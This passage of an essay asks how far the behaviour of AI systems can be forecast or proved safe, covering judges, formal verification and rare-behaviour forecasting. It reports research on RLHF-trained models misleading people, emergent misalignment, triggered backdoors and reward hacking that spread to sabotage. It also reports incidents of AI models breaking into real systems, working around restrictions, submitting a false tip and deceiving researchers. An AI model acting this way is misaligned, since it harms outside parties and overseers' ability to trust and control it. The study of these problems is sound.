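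Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100. If half the candidates are good, 99% of the accepted answers will be good, but if only one candidate in 10,000 is good, about 99% will be bad. A judge who is reliable on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where a wide search would help most. A search through millions of candidates is safe only if $f$, the rate at which the judge accepts bad answers, is far smaller than $g$, the fraction of candidates that are good. Proof checkers can meet this condition, but people seldom can.

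The problem gets worse when a system learns from the judge's decisions. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with rewards based on human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People became more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

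Debate between models can help people judge answers they cannot check themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so part of the judges' success came from an automated check. A dispute about whether a tax policy is harmful would have fewer facts that software could confirm.

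### Software, chips and drugs

Software is close to mathematics in this respect. *Theorem Proving in Lean* notes that once someone has described a program or hardware in mathematical terms, showing that it is correct becomes a form of theorem proving. The description is often the weak point. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the parts the proofs covered. The bugs came from assumptions about everything else, such as how the operating system and the network would behave.

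Chip makers have a strong reason to check designs in advance, because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. In 1994 a professor found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a table inside it was missing five entries. The error cost Intel $475 million, and the company later used formal proof to check much of its chips' arithmetic. Such proofs did not cover Spectre, a weakness that researchers disclosed in 2018. Affected chips calculated correctly, but an attacker could steal secrets by timing certain operations.

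Medicine allows much less proof. A chemist can confirm that a molecule sticks to its target, but no formal statement defines "safe in people", so researchers test a drug on cells and animals and then on a few volunteers. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose about 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. The animals were a poor model of the human immune system. The doctors had dosed the men within minutes of one another, so the others had already received the drug when the first man reacted. An official inquiry recommended leaving time between volunteers in such trials.

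Developers can check an unexpected program written by an AI by proving some of its properties and then running it in a sandbox. A surprising drug still has to go through trials, even if the AI that designed it has an excellent record.

### Proofs about systems in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending proof to AI systems that act in the world. It argues that dangerous AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety when the risk is above some level. In its approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof others can check that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability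 of harm instead of ruling it out.

A simple case is an AI that drives a train towards a red signal $d$ metres away. If the train is moving at speed $v$ and its brakes can slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, it can stop in time when

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Engineers can put a small filter between the AI and the controls. Before each command takes effect, the filter calculates the resulting speed and distance to the signal, and brakes instead if the train would no longer be able to stop in time. Braking over a distance $x$ reduces both the stopping distance and the distance to the signal by $x$, so a train that can stop in time will remain able to. Engineers can therefore prove, without understanding the AI or predicting its commands, that the train will never pass the signal, whatever the AI commands.

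But the proof assumes that they know $b$. Suppose they set it at 0.8, which lets a train travelling at 40 metres per second stop in 1,000 metres. If wet leaves on the track reduce the true figure to 0.4, the train will pass the signal at about 28 metres per second, or roughly 100 kilometres an hour. The proof's logic is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet track allows.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and people have no models of biology or society accurate enough to support strong guarantees about most of the harms they fear from AI. Better proof-writing won't make those models more accurate. The labor of writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle too. In 2009 a team needed about 20 person-years to verify an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The work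 on Fermat and Riemann suggests that AI will remove much of this labor, but a proof about the train would still depend on the value of $b$.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its assumptions are cautious. Engineers could prove that the train stops for every value of $b$ down to 0.4, though this would make journeys slower in good weather. They would also need to prove only that the constraint holds, so the AI could still save energy or make up lost time in ways they didn't foresee. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed similar work with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the proposal.

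The reply is strongest when the constraint concerns something engineers control. If an office agent can pay for things only through a short program that keeps a running total, engineers can prove that the agent will never spend more than £500 that way. They can't prove that it will spend the money well or that its emails won't mislead a supplier, because either proof would need a reliable model of how people behave.

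## How well can the behaviour of today's general models be forecast?

Developers make most of their forecasts about general models by measuring what a model has done and extrapolating. For example, they can't prove that an office agent will never mislead a supplier, but they can have it write a few thousand test emails and count the misleading ones. How well this works depends on what they want to forecast.

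A general model's average performance is the easiest thing to forecast. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes forecasting very accurately how well the finished model would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular skills were harder to forecast. On one reasoning test in the report, GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly, although larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones and extending that trend would have suggested a low score.

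### Good at hard tasks and bad at easy ones

A general model's success on hard tasks is an unreliable guide to how it will do on easier ones, because models' abilities are uneven in ways that people's usually aren't. If a person can solve university-level mathematics problems, we can safely assume that they can add, but we can't safely assume this of a model. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the models weren't fully reliable at any level of difficulty. Larger and more heavily trained models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more answers that looked sensible but were wrong.

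People who work with a model don't necessarily notice where its abilities end. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. Those who could were faster and better at most of the tasks. But the researchers had included a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without.

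Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. In March 2026, models that could write working software still proposed illegal chess moves in scattered positions.

A model's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition. A forecast based on that score alone would be the same for the easiest question and the hardest, so it would not help users decide which questions to trust the model with.

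### Matching abilities to demands

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* called for forecasts of whether a system will do a particular job well, and several of the people who wrote it later built a method for making them. In the General Scales work, a language model rates each test question on 18 scales, following written rubrics that people can also apply. The scales run from 0 to 5 or more and cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe.

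Some of the scales measure things that make a question easier or harder without changing the ability it requires. A model may answer a famous puzzle correctly because the puzzle was in its training data, so one scale measures how unusual a question is. Another measures how much work the question contains. If an exercise has ten simple sums and earns a mark only when all ten are right, a model that gets each sum right 97% of the time will earn the mark only 74% of the time. A separate measure, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess.

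Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, then used the questions to test 15 models. A model's results give it an ability level on each scale. For a simplified example with four scales, suppose a model's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a new question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2. The forecast therefore includes the reason for the expected failure, which a developer can use to work out what would have to improve.

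To make forecasts, they trained a small program, called an assessor, to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's ratings. They compared it with predictors that use the question's wording directly, including fine-tuned language models. The assessor performed better, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in its training. This is plausible because unfamiliar wording gives the other predictors little useful information, but a new kind of question may still require familiar abilities.

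Microsoft Research, where some of the team worked, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for two large models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. How good this is depends on how often the models succeeded. If a model gets 80% of its questions right, always predicting success would also be right 80% of the time, so 88% accuracy would remove only two-fifths of the errors. The same accuracy would be much more impressive for a model that gets half its questions right.

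The ability levels also give some idea of what to expect from a new model. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved their mathematics, logic and, more surprisingly, understanding of other minds. Researchers have since used the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions that can replace a long, expensive test.

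These methods forecast only whether a model will give the right answer. An agent could delete somebody's files while completing its task correctly, and the assessor would still count it as a success. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for tendencies that affect safety. Such tendencies would be harder to measure because the most worrying behaviour is also the rarest.

### From 900 queries to 90,000

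Suppose a developer sends a model 900 test queries and gets no harmful answers. The true rate could still be one in 300, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At that rate, the model would give about 300 harmful answers to the next 90,000 queries. Companies with popular models receive billions of queries, so they can't rule out rare behaviour just because it didn't appear in a test.

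A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, because software picks its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour in question. Two queries with chances of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will probably both look safe after a single answer, but the difference between them is useful for forecasting.

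Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the task is to predict how high the worst ones will be in a much larger sample. Civil engineers have a similar problem when they use 50 years of river levels to estimate the worst flood in 500 years. Both can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

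$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

and they estimate the constants $C$ and $\beta$ from the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 above about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore forecast a serious problem even if every answer in the test was harmless.

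The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small sample and compare it with the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

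Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average error in the probabilities themselves was still under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would often have thought a model safer than it was.

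In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases in this test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each query has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries is more than 99.99%.

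Jones and colleagues then forecast what a model would do when nobody was trying to misuse it. Developers usually give a model standing instructions, such as to act as a friendly medical assistant, and some instructions might make it more likely to seek power or avoid being switched off. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would make a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. They caution that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in practice.

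### When the queries change

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. The experiments were designed to make this true. In practice, people who want harmful instructions will try new approaches when the old ones fail, and ordinary users will give a better model tasks they wouldn't have given the last one. Flood forecasts have the same weakness, since records from before a city was built upstream may be a poor guide to later floods.

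The experiments checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast about billions of queries would require running billions of queries. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody can confirm this in advance.

Developers can partly deal with both problems by drawing test queries from real use and by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. They would then notice if the worst queries were getting more dangerous, perhaps in time to act. But they can't apply a forecast made for one kind of situation to a very different one. This is how the theoretical limit described earlier appears in practice, since an observer can rule out few of an agent's decisions once the agent's environment has changed enough.

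Changes to the model can matter as much as changes to the queries, and in early 2025 one such change surprised nearly everyone.

### What insecure code taught a model

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. None of the examples contained anything about ethics, people or AI. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what its one wish would be or what to do about boredom. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity, or recommended something dangerous.

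This happened about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set they had fixed beforehand. The original GPT-4o almost never did it. The same training had very little effect on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, so even someone who knew about the effect could not have assumed that every model would show it.

Further experiments helped to explain the result. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved on other subjects, so the flaws themselves were not the cause. A likely explanation is that training on quiet sabotage strengthens a general tendency to act like the sort of character who would do it. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. This version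 also behaved badly on other subjects mainly when the trigger was present, so it would have seemed normal to a tester who didn't know about the trigger.

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers to find out whether the results were predictable. The researchers were given a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Mixing the real results with others made it difficult for respondents to claim afterwards that they had known all along. They rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the hostility to humans. The survey doesn't show exactly how unlikely they thought the results were, because a rating of surprise isn't a probability.

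Neither the type of behaviour nor the individual outputs were foreseen here, but the type of behaviour soon became foreseeable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, identified an internal pattern, linked to villainous characters in the training text, that became more active in the affected models. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change.

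Anthropic then checked whether anything similar could happen in its own training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes the resulting paper from November 2025, in which an experimental model learned to cheat on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers prevented most of the spread to these other behaviours by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The control with the security class is consistent with this, since in both cases the model did the same thing but with permission.

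These results give some support to the claim in Claude's constitution that training a narrow habit can change behaviour elsewhere. They support it best for plainly harmful habits, such as cheating or sabotage. Neither experiment tested a much milder habit like always recommending professional help.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model makes a mistake, it may make the same one every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the balance between the two. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

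$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a model estimates a quantity whose true value is 100. If it always answers 120, its squared error is 400 and its incoherence is 0. If it answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average squared error is still 400, but its incoherence is 1 because its average answer is correct.

Anyone who has seen the first model's mistake can predict the next one exactly. With the second model, nobody can say which way the next answer will be wrong, though it is easy to predict how often each error will occur. This difference also matters for safety, because an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal, which is what Yudkowsky fears, would make consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable models would fail like that or as a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

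In one study, the longer models spent reasoning and taking actions, the more incoherent their failures became. This held for every task and leading model the researchers measured. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often no more consistent, and sometimes less so. The researchers conclude that making models bigger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

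Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose that when a model reasons for longer, its squared bias falls from 100 to 20 and its variance falls from 100 to 80. Its total error has halved, but its incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%. Higher incoherence therefore doesn't mean that longer reasoning has made a model worse or harder to predict overall.

Inconsistent errors are easier to remove when a model answers questions than when it takes actions. A user can ask a model the same question ten times and take the most common answer, which cancels out many of the random mistakes. An agent can't do the same when emailing a customer, because the customer receives every email it sends.

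Nor does a high average rule out the occasional failure that is coherent from start to finish. In 2026, Anthropic investigated several.

### Claude on the open internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to get into a security company's database, all while still trying to solve the exercise.

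Anthropic blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The company had already reported milder forms of both, such as another Claude model that talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business. The type of behaviour was therefore known, but Anthropic says its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". None of its tests had combined mixed signals about whether the network was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

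Anthropic's first explanation was also mistaken. In July it had said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The company later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the network was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A forecaster who trusted the model's written reasoning would have expected it to stop much sooner. The same reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which treated the environment as simulated and so found no harm.

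The outcome also depended partly on chance. A second model, used only for internal research, identified its target as real and stopped its attack. But when the researchers restarted the run from various points, the model continued attacking in most of the new runs. Someone who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile reported problems in its own tests of Mythos 5. These differed from Anthropic's because AISI had turned on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations. It is instructive to set this figure beside those from the September assessment:

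| Where investigators looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| About 481 million records of Claude models in training and testing | 4 incidents of serious unauthorised access |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| Simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs |
| Simulated version of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Similar behaviour in about 30% of runs |

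The rows count somewhat different things, but that doesn't explain such a wide range. These actions were extremely rare across everything Anthropic examined but very common in one kind of situation. A forecast based on a random sample of the 481 million records would almost certainly have missed them. Anthropic found a high rate with a test built around the incidents, and it knew to build that test only because they had happened.

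Even the last two rows are uncertain as forecasts. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic doesn't know how far the results apply to the real world. It is hard to make such a test both safe and indistinguishable from reality, so a model that can tell the difference may behave differently in real use. Anthropic says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

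### The false tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, found ways to reach data that required payment or an access token, or got around limits in one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

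In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

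The instructions for this job prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They didn't rule out filling in forms. Nobody could have predicted the specific murder case, but a system that performs made-up tasks on random pages will eventually find a form that matters to someone. The designers could have foreseen this type of mistake but didn't, much as the GenProg researchers hadn't thought to protect their answer files.

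In most of the other cases, Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping," a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence." This is close to the recklessness in the September assessment, so by October this kind of failure was fairly predictable. Knowing about the tendency isn't enough to predict which restriction a model will try to get around, but it does suggest that impossible tasks are particularly worth testing.

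Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Cutting off access doesn't depend on predicting what Claude will do, so it also works against workarounds that nobody has imagined, provided that nobody misconfigures the block again.

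### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had reportedly planned to launch it in October as a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

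People have worried about deception and overreach in AI for decades, and OpenAI was testing for alignment problems because it thought they might occur. But it apparently did not expect this model to fail, since it had planned a launch for the following month. The predecessor was good enough to release, and the new model was supposed to improve on it. Its alignment did not improve along with its abilities, and nobody could have inferred this from the abilities alone.

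OpenAI decided not to release the model because it expected the behaviour it saw in tests to carry over to real use. That forecast seems sensible, but no one will be able to check it, because the public will not use the model. The same is true whenever developers heed a warning. The forecasts that people can check are disproportionately the ones that said a model was safe, so a list of known failures makes testing look worse than it is.

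### Surprises that nobody reports

The record is also skewed because companies have little reason to write up harmless surprises. An agent may find an unexpected but acceptable way to fix a bug thousands of times a day without anyone reporting it. Engineers may not even notice, because the bug is gone. Anthropic searched its 481 million records for signs of internet access and unauthorised activity, not for unexpected actions that the people who set the tasks would have welcomed.

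We therefore can't estimate from incident reports what fraction of unforeseen actions are harmful. Surprises from AI agents seem nearly always bad in these reports and nearly always good in the year's mathematical results.

Some harmful surprises are also missing from the record. The false tip went undetected for more than two months. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four break-ins, which took place in January. The company found it in August while gathering records for outside investigators. It then ran a much larger search and found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring about its own tests. But that search covered records from training and testing, and a company that runs someone else's model on its own computers may keep no comparable records.

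## Does unforeseeable behaviour imply unsafe behaviour?

Most AI incidents that make the news involve an action nobody expected, so people easily infer that a system is unsafe if we can't foresee what it will do. They could mean any of three things. The logical claim is that unforeseeable behaviour is always unsafe. The evidential claim is that it is unsafe more often than foreseeable behaviour, which would make surprise a warning sign. The practical claim is that nobody can show such behaviour to be safe, even if it is. Someone could reject the logical claim and still refuse to switch a system on because of the practical one.

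### Harmless surprises and dangerous certainties

Unforeseeable behaviour doesn't logically imply unsafe behaviour. A chess engine on an ordinary computer makes moves that surprise its opponents but can't hurt them. Predictable behaviour can also be unsafe. In June 2016 the American road safety regulator warned owners of certain Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003 that their airbag inflators had up to a 50% chance of rupturing in a crash, which could spray metal fragments at the driver. Because the regulator could forecast this danger unusually well, it told people not to drive the cars except to a dealer for repair.

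Unforeseeable behaviour can still logically imply unsafe behaviour if a system counts as "safe" only when we know beforehand that it is harmless. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that an advanced AI that turned out to be harmless, without anyone having known this beforehand, "wasn't safe in the sense required". Kuhn repeated the argument in a shorter post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, and a reader objected that the step from "unpredictable" to "unsafe" relied on a definition of safety that Kuhn hadn't stated. Kuhn replied that a system is dangerous if we don't know what it wants, because ignorance makes caution rational.

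Caution may well be rational when people don't know whether a system is safe, but that is a practical claim about how they should act. If an engineer loses the inspection report for a sound bridge, the bridge is as strong as before, though she may be right to close it until someone inspects it again. To reopen it, she needs to know that it will hold, but she doesn't need to predict how it will sway in every gust.

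### Is surprise a warning sign?

Incident reports can't settle the evidential claim, because companies rarely write up harmless surprises. To illustrate what would follow if it were true, suppose hypothetically that an office agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 surprise its supervisor and 100 cause harm, and that half of the harmful actions are among the surprising ones. Then 5% of the surprising actions are harmful, compared with about 0.05% of the rest.

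Surprise would be an excellent warning sign here, since surprising actions are about 100 times as likely to be harmful as other actions. But a supervisor who blocked every surprising action would stop 950 harmless actions to prevent 50 harmful ones, and would still miss the other half of the harmful actions, which surprise nobody. Blocking every surprise might be worthwhile if the agent ran a power station, but probably not if it arranged meetings.

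Behaviour can sometimes cause harm because people don't expect it. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) lists unexpected behaviour among the things that can make a car hazardous when none of its parts has failed. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The driver behind sees an empty road in front of the car and has no reason to expect it to brake.

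Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that courts follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them, and that an AI that takes over such work should be predictable to the people it governs. If an AI decided benefit claims in ways that no applicant could foresee, families couldn't plan their spending, even if the AI could justify every decision.

The claim that unforeseeable behaviour is evidence of unsafe behaviour is most plausible where other people have to act on their own predictions of what the system will do, as they do in traffic. It is much weaker where someone can examine an output before using it, as a mathematician can check a surprising proof.

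### Does alignment require prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the practical claim in detail. They begin with a target set of acceptable outcomes, which could be as modest as human survival or as ambitious as utopia. Alignment means building an AI whose values match people's. They argue that knowing that an AI is aligned requires predicting whether its behaviour will tend to produce outcomes in the target set, so prediction is a more basic problem than alignment.

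An obvious reply is that AlphaGo's programmers didn't have to predict its moves, because they knew it was trying to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict every output, which would defeat the purpose of building the system. But they ask how anyone would know what a general AI is trying to do, and consider three views of what its goal might be:

- The goal may be a summary of what the AI tends to do, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they eat them. In that case, nobody can know the goal without already being able to predict the behaviour.
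- The AI may have learned the goal in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When it gets hold of some red paint outside the maze, it paints the ground, because what it had learned was to prefer red.
- Engineers may have written the goal into the system directly. This would solve the problem, but they call it a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of AI that companies are building.

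*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more realistic version of the robot example. Developers train an agent to predict whether computer code is correct, and every label in the training data is right. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what a human engineer would conclude. Both policies are optimal throughout training, and they give different answers only when the agent meets code that would fool the engineer.

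Critics add that people need to know an AI's goals more exactly as it becomes more capable. Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce traffic delays and forgets to mention noise. If the AI can only retime the traffic lights, the omission will do little damage. If it can also plan the route of every lorry in the city, it may send them past homes at night. The same omission can do more harm because a more capable AI has more ways to reduce delays by making streets noisier, and is better at finding them.

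If the precision needed grows faster than people's ability to find out what an AI wants, a sufficiently capable general system might be "inherently unsafe". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this possibility deserves serious attention but don't claim to have proved it. If it is true, they think safety research should concentrate on preventing such systems from being built. Researchers would then have to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, and governments would have to suppress the dangerous kind. They admit that no political option is appealing.

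They are right that nobody can vouch for a system without predicting something about it, but this is close to true by definition, because "it won't hurt anyone" is itself a prediction. How much someone has to predict matters more, and people can predict that an AI will be safe without knowing its goals or actions. With the braking filter described earlier, engineers who know how well a train's brakes work can be sure it will stop before a red signal without knowing the AI driver's goals or what it will command.

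Kuhn's own comparison with fire supports this reply. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, he writes that people tamed fire by working out where to use it for tightly constrained tasks "without burning the house down". A fireplace keeps the house safe because its bricks don't burn, so nobody has to predict the flames.

The reply also answers part of the argument about precision. The traffic AI was dangerous because it could redirect lorries, and the city could have withheld that power. But the reply gets weaker as people give AI broader jobs. An AI with enough freedom to run a company can also do a lot of damage, so its owners do need to know what it is trying to do.

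### Two rules that pass the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that no amount of testing could show which rules a language model has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules it might learn. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. The model's behaviour in every test before that date would fit both rules equally well. No one has tested a model that really had power over humanity, so Arvan concludes that safety tests can create only an illusion of safety.

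The same reasoning would apply to a bridge. Fifty years of traffic fit the rule that the bridge will hold, but they also fit the rule that it will hold only until next Tuesday. Engineers still trust the bridge because they know of no property of steel that depends on the date, so the second rule is less likely even though it fits the same evidence.

Arvan's argument is more worrying for AI than for bridges because, as he points out, models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model with harmful goals would then have a reason to behave well until the test was over. This is a good reason to distrust tests that a model can recognise, but it doesn't show that all evidence about models is worthless.

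He proposes treating AI as we treat people, with policing, military power and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But deterrence also depends on prediction, because a threat works only on an agent that cares about what it would lose and thinks it might get caught. If tests can't reveal what a model has learned, we can't use them to find out whether a threat would work on it.

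### What happens on the way

Even if people know an AI's goal and are sure it will succeed, they may not know what else it will do. A *side effect* is a result that isn't part of the goal. When people give each other instructions, they don't mention most side effects because everyone knows to avoid them. A customer who orders a pizza doesn't tell the courier not to drive across the neighbour's garden.

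False beliefs can also make a harmless goal dangerous. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the destination, so the drone will set the pizza down in traffic. An inspector who examined only the drone's goal would find nothing wrong.

Good results on average can hide harmful side effects. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness without treatment, and 60% recover if they take a drug. These rates are consistent with the drug harming nobody and helping an extra 10% of patients. They are also consistent with the drug curing the 50% who would have stayed ill and making 40% ill who would have recovered without it, while the other 10% recover either way.

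Bellot and colleagues prove a related result about AI. They define a decision as harmful to someone if that person would have been better off under a default alternative. An observer who sees an AI's actions and their outcomes can generally only set upper and lower limits on how much of this harm the AI expects to cause. The observer learns even less about fairness, because no record of behaviour can show whether the AI believes that a person would have had the same result as a member of a different group.

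### The engineer who can't explain the aeroplane

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the maker of a general AI to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will fly by flapping its wings, inflating itself with helium or some other means, but assures everyone that the design is "very, very safe". They concede that this would be bad public relations, but find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence that works on unforeseen problems.

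One proposal is to verify what the system is trying to do. An inspector who examined an AI's design might be able to confirm that it was searching for ethical solutions, without knowing which one it would find.

They also insist that the assurance be worth something. An alchemist might say that he has no idea how the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold, but that it certainly will. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a procedure that won't declare an AI safe unless it really is. One way to judge a proposed procedure is to ask how often a dangerous AI would pass it. By Bayes' rule,

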